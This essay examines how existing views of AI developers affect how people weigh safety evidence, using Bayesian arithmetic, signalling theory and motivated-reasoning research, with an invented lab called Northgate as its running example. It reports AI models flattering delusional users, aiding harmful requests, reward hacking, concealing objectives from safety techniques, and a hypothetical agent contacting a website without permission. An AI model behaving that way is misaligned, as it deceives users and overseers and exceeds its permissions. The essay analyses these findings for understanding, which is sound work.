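# How existing views of AI developers shape the way people weigh safety evidence

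## Who judges AI safety evidence, and what they can do with it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. These companies, usually called AI developers or labs, train models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data. They sell access to the models through chatbots, coding tools and agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Few people outside the labs can test a model thoroughly, so most depend on what others report, and many already have an opinion of the company before they see a report.

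Psychologists and marketing researchers have long studied how people's existing opinions affect the way they interpret new evidence, mainly about political questions and consumer products. Studies of AI developers are recent and few, so applying the older results to an AI lab means extrapolating from other subjects.

A *prior attitude* is the favourable or unfavourable view of a developer or model that a person holds before seeing a piece of evidence. *Safety evidence* is any finding that bears on whether a model or its developer is safe, such as a test result, an incident report, an outside evaluation or staff testimony. Developers publish much of theirs in a *system card*, a report on the company's tests of a model, published when the model is released. In a simple test, evaluators send the model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. In red-teaming, they try to get past its safeguards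 with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Much of this work still happens inside the labs, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, so the developer often knows the most about a bad result and also has the most to lose from it.

### What each group has at stake

Some people benefit from a developer's good reputation whether or not it is deserved. Others benefit only if it is accurate, because an undeserved reputation leads them to trust a model that will fail to work as they expect. Most groups have both interests to some degree.

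Users come closest to simply wanting the evidence to be accurate. They hand over personal data, which Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that hackers could access, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They also take advice from a model that may flatter them. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported that, in long simulated conversations, every model they tested from Anthropic and OpenAI at times endorsed the decisions of simulated users who seemed delusional. But users who have come to rely on a chatbot also have a reason to hope that such findings are exaggerated.

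Business customers build their own products on a developer's model, so they inherit its faults and can be drawn into the developer's disputes. Nolan (2026) described one such dispute in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Anthropic refused a condition that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might delay or drop purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Government agencies bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so nearly all the money at risk comes from customers who have no part in the dispute.

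Investors now have a financial stake in Anthropic's reputation. The company raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and its market value reached about $2 trillion on the first day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the company set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares for retail investors. Some users of its chatbot therefore presumably own part of the company. Anthropic told buyers that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Raising alarm about safety can also benefit AI companies financially. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound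 alarm on AI safety* that the leading labs use safety as a reason to shut out smaller competitors.

Employees depend on their company for pay, shares and professional standing. Their testimony carries weight because they also know things that nobody outside the company can check.

Outside researchers need access to models and records that only the labs can grant, and they need a reputation for independence, which working closely with a lab may put in doubt. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported the same doubt about third-party testing as a whole. Conrad Stosz, who once led the US government's AI testing office and now works for the evaluator Transluce, told the Associated Press, in the report that the Los Angeles Times ran, that the labs are vowing to pick particular evaluators to grade them. Working closely with labs does not always keep researchers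 from criticizing them. Alan Chan and Sam Manning have written papers with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they still said publicly that the labs had repeatedly left internal safeguards undeployed, according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*.

Journalists need both readers and company insiders who will talk to them, and they choose which result goes in the headline. In late 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published new results from a tracker that compares leading models on 17 measures. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) led with the poor results of open models, which anyone can download. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* presented the same tracker as good news about two companies, and each headline fits some of the results.

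Officials decide whether to buy, restrict or regulate a model, and they have past decisions of their own to defend. US officials are reading new findings about Anthropic's model Claude while their government fights the company in court.

Any harm a model does falls on the public, including people who never use one. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. Many people are also already wary of AI in general. In a US experiment, which the researchers summarise in Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, 744 people read about recent advances in AI and 747 about non-AI advances on the same topics. The AI group trusted what it read much less, with the widest gap on personal relationships and the narrowest on medicine. The experiment compared technologies,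 not companies, but it suggests that some of the public's distrust of a lab has little to do with that lab.

### Kinds of safety evidence

AI developers, their rivals, independent evaluators, government bodies and departing employees have each produced both reassuring and alarming safety evidence.

Anthropic's prospectus is an example of a developer disclosing alarming evidence about its own models. Nolan reported that the company told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment (how far a model's aims match what its makers intended). A year earlier, Bowman and colleagues had reached the more reassuring conclusion that neither of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models was "egregiously misaligned". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading,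 chief executive Dario Amodei pledged that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". This pledge is a statement of intent, so it isn't evidence of how a model behaves.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models. For Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. They were more worried by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, including some for advice on planning terrorist attacks. A Claude model did the scoring without seeing which model it was scoring, unless that model named itself. OpenAI (2025) published its tests of Anthropic's models on the same day. A rival has a motive to find fault, so its praise is worth noticing, but a rival whose own models are being tested in return also has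 a motive to be polite.

Gray Swan, an independent evaluator, runs a tracker that measures, among other things, reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. Google did far better on a test of hidden malicious instructions, where attacks on its Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst score, 94.3 per cent, even though Gray Swan had developed 12 new tests together with Nvidia. Gray Swan says in UA.News that it pays for its public assessments and keeps editorial control, but the collaboration means it is not completely independent of the developers it evaluates.

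In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government testing office that Stosz used to lead, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models. Testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. These figures may be sound, but they favour American developers, and part of CAISI's job is to advance American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as proof that "American AI dominates".

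Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that drew more than 125 million views. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and said he had nothing to gain from its valuation, because staff receive their first shares after six months. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that statement received much less attention.

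Whether a finding reassures or alarms readers depends partly on what they expected. Claude Opus 5.5 had a reward-hacking rate of 4.1 per cent, which is low compared with Gemini's but would seem high to anyone who had assumed zero. Readers of Anthropic's prospectus differed in the same way. Nolan thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public, while the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Nolan was comparing the prospectus with other companies' filings, while thezvi seems to have been comparing it with how Anthropic talks about the danger elsewhere.

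### Responses to an unwelcome finding

Suppose an outside evaluator tests the newest model from Northgate, an invented lab, on 100 simulated office tasks. In nine of them, the model sends a customer's private data to the wrong person. Northgate's system card had reported the same figure a month earlier. The leaks contradict an admirer's belief that Northgate builds safe models, while the matching figures contradict a critic's belief that it hides its faults.

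| Response | The admirer, on the leaks | The critic, on the matching figures |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it | "The model is less safe than I thought." | "Northgate was more honest than I thought." |
| Discount it | "A hundred staged tasks is a small test." | "One matching number could be luck." |
| Confine it to a special case | "It has a problem with office work, and only there." | "They are honest about data leaks. That is no guide to what they report about weapons." |
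| Question the motive | "Evaluators get attention by finding faults." | "Northgate published the figure to look candid." |
| Move the other way | "If that is the worst they could find, it is even safer than I thought." | "Nobody volunteers a fault unless there is a bigger one behind it. I trust them less now." |

A reader who accepts a finding changes their view by about as much as the finding warrants. One who discounts it changes their view less because they consider the evidence weak. One who confines it believes the result but refuses to generalise from it. A reader may also question the motives of whoever reported the finding, which requires no opinion about the method. Finally, a reader's view may move further from what the evidence supports, which researchers call a backfire effect.

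People mix these responses, and what they say doesn't reliably show how much their beliefs have changed. For example, someone who admires the developer may complain about the evaluator but still stop pasting customer records into the model.

Resisting safety evidence is not always a mistake. Bowman and colleagues tested OpenAI's models without some of the usual outside safeguards, and themselves warned that many of their findings would not carry over to ChatGPT. Doubting a source's motive can also be reasonable, because a claim is weaker evidence if the source would have made it whether or not it was true. Bayesian updating quantifies this effect. But people can raise the same objections because of motivated reasoning, in which wanting a particular conclusion influences their judgment.

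### Model, company and policy

A person's beliefs about a model, attitude to the company and policy views can each change while the others stay the same. Beliefs about a model concern what it does, how often and with what harm. Attitude to a company is how much the person likes and trusts it, and policy views are opinions about what governments or the industry should do. The admirer could finish the Northgate report thinking worse of the model but better of the company for publishing the fault. The critic could accept that the system card was accurate and still want a law that requires outside tests.

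Coxon's resignation shows that people who know the technology well can agree about its danger but disagree about the company building it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Both men added that current models pose no such threat, so they were agreeing about future systems. Coxon called Anthropic's entry into the race "a hubristic gamble", while Hubinger wrote that the company was "trying its best", though without a plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon also suggested a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, but Hubinger's agreement about the danger did not commit him to supporting one.

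Lutnick, by contrast, drew a policy conclusion directly from DeepSeek's weakness, which he said "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A reader can accept the 94 per cent figure and reject that conclusion, for instance because a company can download a DeepSeek model and run it behind its own safeguards. The distinction also matters for research, because asking people how much they trust a lab doesn't measure what they believe about its models.

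## What a rational reader does with a claim from a distrusted company

When a lab makes a statement about one of its models, readers can learn about both the model and the lab. Bayesian updating is the standard method for working out how much readers should change their opinion of each. A reader revises the probability of a claim according to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The method doesn't specify the starting probabilities, so two readers can both apply it correctly and still disagree.

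### Bayes' rule when the source may not be candid

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reader who gives a probability of 0.30 to a model being dangerous has odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. New evidence changes the odds through one multiplication:

> odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

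The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Jern, Chang and Kemp explained in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that a ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The likelihood ratio of a lab's statement depends on whether the lab is candid, so a rational reader considers both whether the model is dangerous and whether the lab is candid. This makes four possible cases. The reader gives each case a probability, multiplies it by the chance that the lab would make the statement in that case, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Adding the results for the two cases with a dangerous model gives the updated probability that the model is dangerous, and adding those for the two cases with a candid lab gives the updated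 probability that the lab is candid.

### A warning from Northgate

Suppose that Northgate, the invented lab from the earlier example, warns that its newest model is dangerous. Before the warning, the admirer and the critic both put the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.30, so they differ only in their opinion of the lab. The admirer puts the probability that Northgate is candid at 0.8, and the critic puts it at 0.2. A candid lab would issue the warning with probability 0.9 if the model is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe. If Northgate is not candid, it is a promotional lab, which uses alarming claims to advertise its models' power and would issue the warning with probability 0.9 either way.

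| Case | Chance of a warning | Admirer, before | Admirer, before × chance | Critic, before | Critic, before × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, candid lab | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.216 | 0.06 | 0.054 |
| Dangerous model, promotional lab | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.054 | 0.24 | 0.216 |
| Safe model, candid lab | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.056 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Safe model, promotional lab | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.126 | 0.56 | 0.504 |
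| Total | | 1.00 | 0.452 | 1.00 | 0.788 |

The two rows for a dangerous model add up to 0.270 for both readers. Dividing this by each reader's total gives a new probability of danger of about 0.60 for the admirer and 0.34 for the critic. Both readers think a dangerous model would bring a warning with probability 0.9, but the admirer thinks a safe model would bring one with probability 0.26, and the critic thinks 0.74. The warning's likelihood ratio is therefore about 3.5 for the admirer and only 1.2 for the critic.

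The warning lowers both readers' belief that the lab is candid, to about 0.60 for the admirer and 0.09 for the critic. Both thought the model was probably safe, so they expected a candid lab to issue a warning only about a third of the time and a promotional lab to issue one nine times out of ten.

Suspicion can grow this way without any bias, and without anyone catching Northgate in a false statement. Suppose Northgate warns about its next model too, before anyone knows whether the first warning was right, and both readers again start at 0.30 for danger. The critic now moves only to 0.32, and their belief in Northgate's candour drops to 0.03. The admirer moves to 0.48, compared with 0.60 the first time, and their belief in candour drops to 0.36. Belief in candour falls much less among readers who already expected danger. Someone who starts at 0.70 for danger and 0.8 for candour is still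 at 0.75 for candour after one warning.

An independent test can narrow the disagreement and restore some trust in the company. Suppose an outside evaluator tests the first model and reports that it is dangerous, a result with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 8 for both readers, because the result doesn't depend on Northgate's candour. Belief in danger rises to about 0.92 for the admirer and 0.81 for the critic, so the gap between them shrinks from 25 percentage points to 12. Belief in Northgate's candour recovers to about 0.76 and 0.17 respectively, because the warning now looks accurate.

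Trust in Northgate cannot rise above its starting level in this example, however strong the test. Candid and promotional labs are equally likely to warn about a model that really is dangerous, so even complete proof of danger would only return the two readers' trust to 0.8 and 0.2. The critic could reasonably say that Northgate was right this time but would have given the same warning even if the model were safe.

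The repair also depends on both readers accepting that the evaluator is independent. If the critic thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator would report danger with probability 0.8 regardless of what it found, the likelihood ratio drops from 8 to about 1.8, and the critic ends at 0.48 instead of 0.81. Doubts about an evaluator's ties to the labs, like those Stosz raised, can therefore matter as much as the quality of its tests.

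### A reassuring claim from the same lab

Now suppose Northgate announces that the model is safe. The admirer thinks a candid lab would usually say this only about a safe model, so they become more confident that it is safe. The critic's response depends on what they suspect Northgate of doing.

If the critic thinks Northgate hides faults to protect its sales, they would have expected the reassurance whether or not the model was safe, so it barely changes their view of the model. Their trust in the lab falls, but by less than it did after the warning, because they already thought the model was probably safe and would have expected a candid lab to say the same. If the critic thinks Northgate exaggerates dangers for publicity, they would not have expected a reassurance, so they should become more confident that the model is safe and think better of the lab.

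A critic cannot consistently call every warning from Northgate predictable hype and every reassurance a predictable cover-up. If Northgate was almost certain to issue a warning, it was very unlikely to issue a reassurance, because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. The critic can consistently believe that Northgate's statements have nothing to do with the truth, or that it exaggerates some kinds of danger and hides others.

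Labs often support a reassurance with test results in a system card, which give readers more evidence than the claim alone. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, describes two traditions in the theory of communication. In one, the sender can say anything. In the other, the sender can withhold information but not lie, because the receiver can verify what the sender discloses. A system card comes closer to the second if outsiders can repeat its tests. A rational reader then asks which results are missing, since a lab has every reason to publish a good result on a test that readers care about. The admirer and the critic may agree on every figure and still make different guesses about what Northgate left out.

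### Cheap talk and costly signals

So far the chance that a promotional lab would issue a warning has been an assumption. Economists derive such chances from what the sender stands to gain. They call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In the model, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and messages are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

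Suppose, for example, that a model's danger can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and that only the lab knows the value. Readers want to take precautions that match the danger, while the lab would like them to take 0.1 less, because precautions drive customers away. If readers believed exact figures, the lab would understate them. But it can credibly choose between two vague messages. "Lower danger" covers everything from 0 to 0.7, and readers respond with precautions of 0.35, the middle of that range. "Higher danger" covers 0.7 to 1, and readers respond with 0.85. At a danger of exactly 0.7, the lab would like precautions of 0.6, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It prefers to send "lower danger" when the danger is below 0.7 and "higher danger" when it is above.

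The reassuring message in this example covers more than twice as wide a range as the alarming one, so it is less precise. A lab that profits from sounding dangerous would produce the opposite pattern. If the lab wanted precautions at least 0.25 lower than readers did, no dividing point would work and readers should ignore whatever it said, an outcome game theorists call babbling.

*The Confidence Game* (2026), which models AI agents that earn more when people delegate work to them, cites a 1985 result by Sobel on cheap talk: a sender who expects to deal with the same receiver again may tell the truth more often to build credibility. The paper also treats honesty and ability as separate qualities. The Northgate example merges them, even though a lab can be candid about a danger it has misjudged.

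A sender can also support a claim by doing something expensive. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how education could inform employers about workers even if it did not make them more productive. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't enrol. The more productive workers would spend 0.75 to gain 1, so they do, and the employer can tell the groups apart.

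Spence's condition is that a signal must cost less for the people who have the quality it is supposed to show. If education cost both groups the same, however expensive it was, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. In his example, any education requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the groups, but he showed that the result can be wasteful. With equal numbers in the two groups and no signalling, everyone would earn 1.5, which is more than either group keeps after paying for its education.

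CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It defines them as statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it failed to follow through. A lab might publicly commit to testing its models, pay for test facilities, or accept ongoing verification of its conduct. Under Spence's stricter condition, these steps distinguish a careful lab from a careless one only if the careless lab would find them more expensive. A test facility may not meet that condition, because a rich but careless lab could afford one as easily as a careful lab could.

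Withholding a product looks like a stronger signal than a warning, because the lab gives up sales. A lab that withholds a safe and popular model loses all of that income and gains nothing in return, while a lab that withholds a dangerous one avoids the harm and lawsuits that a release might bring. In the Northgate example, suppose that a promotional lab would warn and withhold the model only 30 per cent of the time, whether or not it is dangerous, and that a candid lab behaves as before. The critic's belief in danger then rises from 0.30 to 0.41, and their belief in candour rises slightly to 0.22 instead of falling to 0.09. If a promotional lab would warn and withhold only 10 per cent of the time, belief in danger rises to 0.53 and belief in candour to 0.46.

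In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled a lab that can give a new AI model to defenders, the people who fix software flaws, before attackers get it. Defenders need the head start because they must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only one working exploit. The lab weighs the defenders' welfare against the income it loses by delaying public release, and it does best by giving defenders early access. A lab that didn't care about defenders would release the AI model to everyone at once to avoid losing income, so under these assumptions a delay distinguishes a lab that cares about defenders from one that doesn't. The researchers took their estimates of AI capabilities from a panel of language models, so their results are better evidence about the reasoning behind a delay than about how long a real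 one should last.

The argument weakens if a promotional lab gives up less by withholding a model than it appears to. The lab may sell early access to large customers, gain publicity from the restriction, or lack the computing power to serve the public anyway. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview raises this difficulty. In April 2026, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card but gave access only to selected technology partners. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how hard it is to send a signal without taking the associated action, and how the signal's meaning changes when people have an incentive to misuse it. If investors and journalists reward restricted releases, more labs may restrict releases for show, which would make later restrictions weaker evidence of danger.

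### When rational readers move in opposite directions

In the original warning example, the critic moves less than the admirer but in the same direction, whereas a slightly different suspicion can move them in opposite directions. Suppose both readers believe that a lab that is not candid advertises imaginary dangers but keeps quiet about most real ones for fear of regulators. Such a lab warns with probability 0.9 if its model is safe and only 0.3 if it is dangerous. The admirer, who still assigns a probability of 0.8 to Northgate being candid, raises their belief in danger from 0.30 to 0.56 after the warning. The critic lowers theirs from 0.30 to 0.20. The critic has applied Bayes' rule correctly, even though the change would look like a backfire effect to an observer.

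Jern and colleagues worked out the general conditions under which the same evidence can rationally move two people's beliefs apart. Suppose the two agree on how the evidence comes about and differ only in their starting beliefs. If every influence on the evidence works through the claim itself, they must revise their beliefs in the same direction. If some other factor also affects the evidence, their beliefs may move apart. In their example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player. A lab's candour similarly affects the safety evidence it publishes, so readers who disagree about how candid the lab is may draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

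These conditions can arise even when the numbers are random. Jern and colleagues ran several simulations of 20,000 trials each, using random probabilities and pairs of simulated people who differed only in their starting beliefs. The pairs moved apart in 5 to 12 per cent of trials. The researchers also reinterpreted a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty became more extreme after reading the same two conflicting studies. Participants who expected most researchers to be biased against their view could have dismissed the unwelcome study for that reason. Jern and colleagues claimed only that the original data could not rule out this explanation.

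Readers' trust also affects what sources choose to tell them. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models news outlets whose readers are unsure which outlets are reliable. A rational reader thinks better of an outlet whose reports match what they already believed, for the same reason that an unexpected warning made both readers trust Northgate less. Outlets that want a good reputation therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off. The model predicts less slant when readers also get independent evidence about what happened, and when separately owned outlets compete. The model does not cover AI, but it suggests that a lab or a journalist may lose credibility by accurately reporting a surprising danger, at least until someone else confirms it.

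### How people compare with the model

Jern and colleagues tested their theory on 417 people recruited online, who had to diagnose a patient with a fictional disease. The four possible diseases fell into two classes, and participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, followed by two contradictory test results. In one version, one result pointed to a very rare disease and was probably wrong, so participants should have become more certain of the class they already favoured. When the experimenters first asked which result was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent became more certain, compared with 22 per cent in a control version. Without that question, the most common response, given by 40 per cent, was to become less certain. The researchers claimed only "qualified support" for their theory. Starting beliefs influenced how people read the evidence in roughly the way Bayes' rule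 requires, but many individuals did not follow the rule.

Nobody had strong feelings about those diseases. *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, a 2025 study by Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, used politics, where people have more at stake. In the study, 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans in the United States read about an invented politician whom a prosecutor accused of taking a bribe. A second prosecutor later said that no bribery had taken place. The politician belonged to the participant's own party, the rival party or no stated party. Participants rated the probability of bribery and the reliability of prosecutors before the accusation, after it and after the correction.

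Belief in the bribe rose by 7 to 9 points on a 100-point scale after the accusation and returned to about its starting level after the correction, whichever party the politician belonged to. The accuser lost credibility in every version. Participants rated the accuser about 18 points below prosecutors in general when the politician belonged to their own party or the story named no party, but only about 10 points below when the politician belonged to the rival party. Participants therefore seem to have been lenient towards someone who accused the rival party, rather than harsher than usual towards someone who accused their own.

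Sanna and colleagues thought this difference might reflect motivated reasoning, but they also offered an explanation that matches the Northgate arithmetic. Participants had thought a bribe less likely when the politician was from their own party, so the accusation surprised them more and could reasonably lower their trust in the accuser more. Ratings returned to their starting level for the second prosecutor, not for the accuser. The experiment gives no sign that participants forgave the accuser, but it suggests that their distrust did not spread to other prosecutors. The experiment involved no companies, but if the same holds for AI, a reader who stops believing one lab could still accept a correction from another.

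The study also compared the change in each participant's beliefs with the change Bayes' rule required. Participants estimated how likely a reliable or unreliable prosecutor would be to report bribery if it had or had not happened, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate how far each participant's beliefs should have moved. After the accusation, beliefs moved less than the calculation required. After the correction, average beliefs did not differ significantly from the calculated ones. The researchers took this as a sign of internal consistency, but cautioned that people are not necessarily rational, since they may still reason inconsistently at some stages.

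Another difficulty concerns predictable changes of opinion. A Bayesian critic can expect a warning to hurt Northgate's reputation, but cannot expect to think worse of the lab on average, because if they did, they should lower their opinion now. Before Northgate says anything, the critic in the original example expects a warning with probability 0.79, which would lower their belief in the lab's candour to 0.09. There is a 0.21 chance of no warning, which would raise that belief to 0.62. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 0.20, which is the critic's current belief.

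Dorst argued in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that real people can often predict which way their opinions will move, for instance when they join a group that shares their politics. *Rational Polarization* added that neither different background beliefs nor different levels of trust can make these shifts rational under the standard assumptions. Dorst defends the shifts as rational by giving up some of those assumptions. Others explain them by bias, since Bayes' rule doesn't take into account what a reader hopes is true. A critic who wants Northgate to be dishonest can decide, after reading the warning, that a promotional lab would have issued it nine times out of ten, and then do the rest of the calculation correctly.

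## Schemas and motivated reasoning, and how to tell them from rational distrust

A critic may choose probabilities that suit their conclusion and then calculate correctly from them. They may do this because they sincerely expect a lab like Northgate to behave badly, which psychologists explain with schema theory, or because they want it to be guilty, which psychologists explain with theories of motivated reasoning. Most of the experiments behind these theories have involved politics and made-up problems, not AI labs.

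### How expectations shape the reading of an incident

A *schema* is a stored set of expectations about a kind of person, company or event. Someone who follows AI news may have one for "the responsible lab", which tests its models thoroughly and admits mistakes, and another for "the reckless lab", which rushes its releases and hides its mistakes. Schemas save effort and are often accurate, but they can mislead people when an event fits more than one.

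Suppose that during a test at Northgate, an agent contacts an outside website without permission. An engineer stops the test after six hours. Eleven days later, Northgate reports in a two-page notice that no customer data leaked, but doesn't explain how the engineer noticed the problem.

Expectations affect which details readers focus on. Someone who thinks of Northgate as a responsible lab focuses on the engineer stepping in and the company disclosing what happened, while someone who thinks of it as reckless focuses on the six hours and the eleven days. Both readers then fill gaps in the story with guesses. The admirer assumes that an alarm alerted the engineer and that a careful investigation took eleven days, whereas the critic assumes that the engineer found out by luck and that lawyers caused the delay. Weeks later, either reader may remember these guesses as part of the notice.

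Expectations also affect memory, especially when people have them before they start reading. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes a 1972 experiment by Bransford and Johnson in which people read vague sentences about arranging things into groups. Those who learned before reading that the sentences were about doing laundry recalled more than those who learned it afterwards.

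*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people remembered information that agreed with their views only slightly better than information that contradicted them, with large differences between studies. It also cites research by Sherman and colleagues in which highly prejudiced people paid close attention to information that contradicted a stereotype, in order to explain it away.

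People can explain away an exception by treating it as a special case, which psychologists call *subtyping*. If the critic learns that an alarm did alert the engineer, they may decide that Northgate has a good security team inside a bad company. If the admirer learns that the alarms had been off for weeks, they may blame one badly run test group. Either could be right, since large companies have better and worse departments. But a reader who invents a new category for every exception will never have to change their opinion of the company. Failures spread across several teams and models are harder to set aside, because no single feature separates them from the rest of the company.

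None of this requires a wish. A critic could expect the worst of Northgate and be relieved to find out that they were wrong.

### Reasoning towards a preferred conclusion

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes how people's goals affect their reasoning. Someone with an *accuracy goal* wants the right answer, whatever it is, and reasons in the way they consider most appropriate. Someone with a *directional goal* wants a particular answer and reasons in the way most likely to produce it, for instance by searching their memory for supporting facts. A person can have both goals at once. For example, an investor in Northgate may hope its models are safe but also want to know about any danger before the share price falls.

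According to *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can come up with a justification for it that seems reasonable. The investor could find Northgate's vague notice reassuring, but would struggle to if leaked messages showed managers ordering staff to ignore the alarm.

People can build such a justification by choosing a convenient comparison. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of people who compare a politician they dislike with how politicians should behave, and one they like with how other politicians actually behave. Northgate's notice would look thin next to an official report on an aircraft accident, but generous next to a rival that published nothing. Both comparisons are legitimate, but using the strict one only for labs one dislikes is biased.

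The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge identified more specific mechanisms in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), using two experiments on affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments they agreed with as stronger (the *prior attitude effect*). They also came up with objections to opposing arguments while accepting friendly ones uncritically (*disconfirmation bias*). *Selective exposure* happens earlier, when people choose sources likely to agree with them. A critic of Northgate might mostly read other critics, find them convincing, and be sceptical only of the company's notice. Selective exposure is far from universal, though. Hutmacher and colleagues note that people sometimes seek out opposing views to understand how the other side thinks.

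The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people assess evidence in ways that protect their standing in groups that matter to them, which he calls *identity-protective cognition*. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but they can lose friends for holding an opinion their group rejects. Similarly, one programmer's opinion of Northgate won't change how the company trains its models, but it may matter a great deal to colleagues who all use the company's tools, or to an online group that campaigns against it.

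Careful thinking does not necessarily prevent motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan explained that goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists are sometimes prone to this. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, some studies link scientific reasoning skills to less bias, while others find that people use those skills to defend what they already believe.

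### Why distrust and bias look alike

A person who only wants the truth could behave in almost all of these ways too. They might prefer certain sources because those sources have been right before, and look harder for errors in a surprising claim because surprising claims are more often wrong. Researchers call this *observational equivalence*, meaning that two different causes would produce the same behaviour.

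Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, found that motivated reasoning is hard to tell from rational distrust throughout research on climate opinions. In one experiment they discuss, a message about the scientific consensus strengthened belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among more knowledgeable Republicans. The last group may have rejected the message because they disliked it or because they already had little confidence in climate scientists.

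A person's final estimate cannot show whether they reached it through motivated reasoning or rational distrust. Suppose a critic thinks that Northgate's model leaks data in 20 per cent of tasks, and an evaluator reports 8 per cent. How far the critic moves towards the new figure depends on how reliable they think it is. If they move a quarter of the way, they end at 17 per cent. They might stop there because they do not want to believe good news about Northgate, or because they have seen the evaluator make mistakes.

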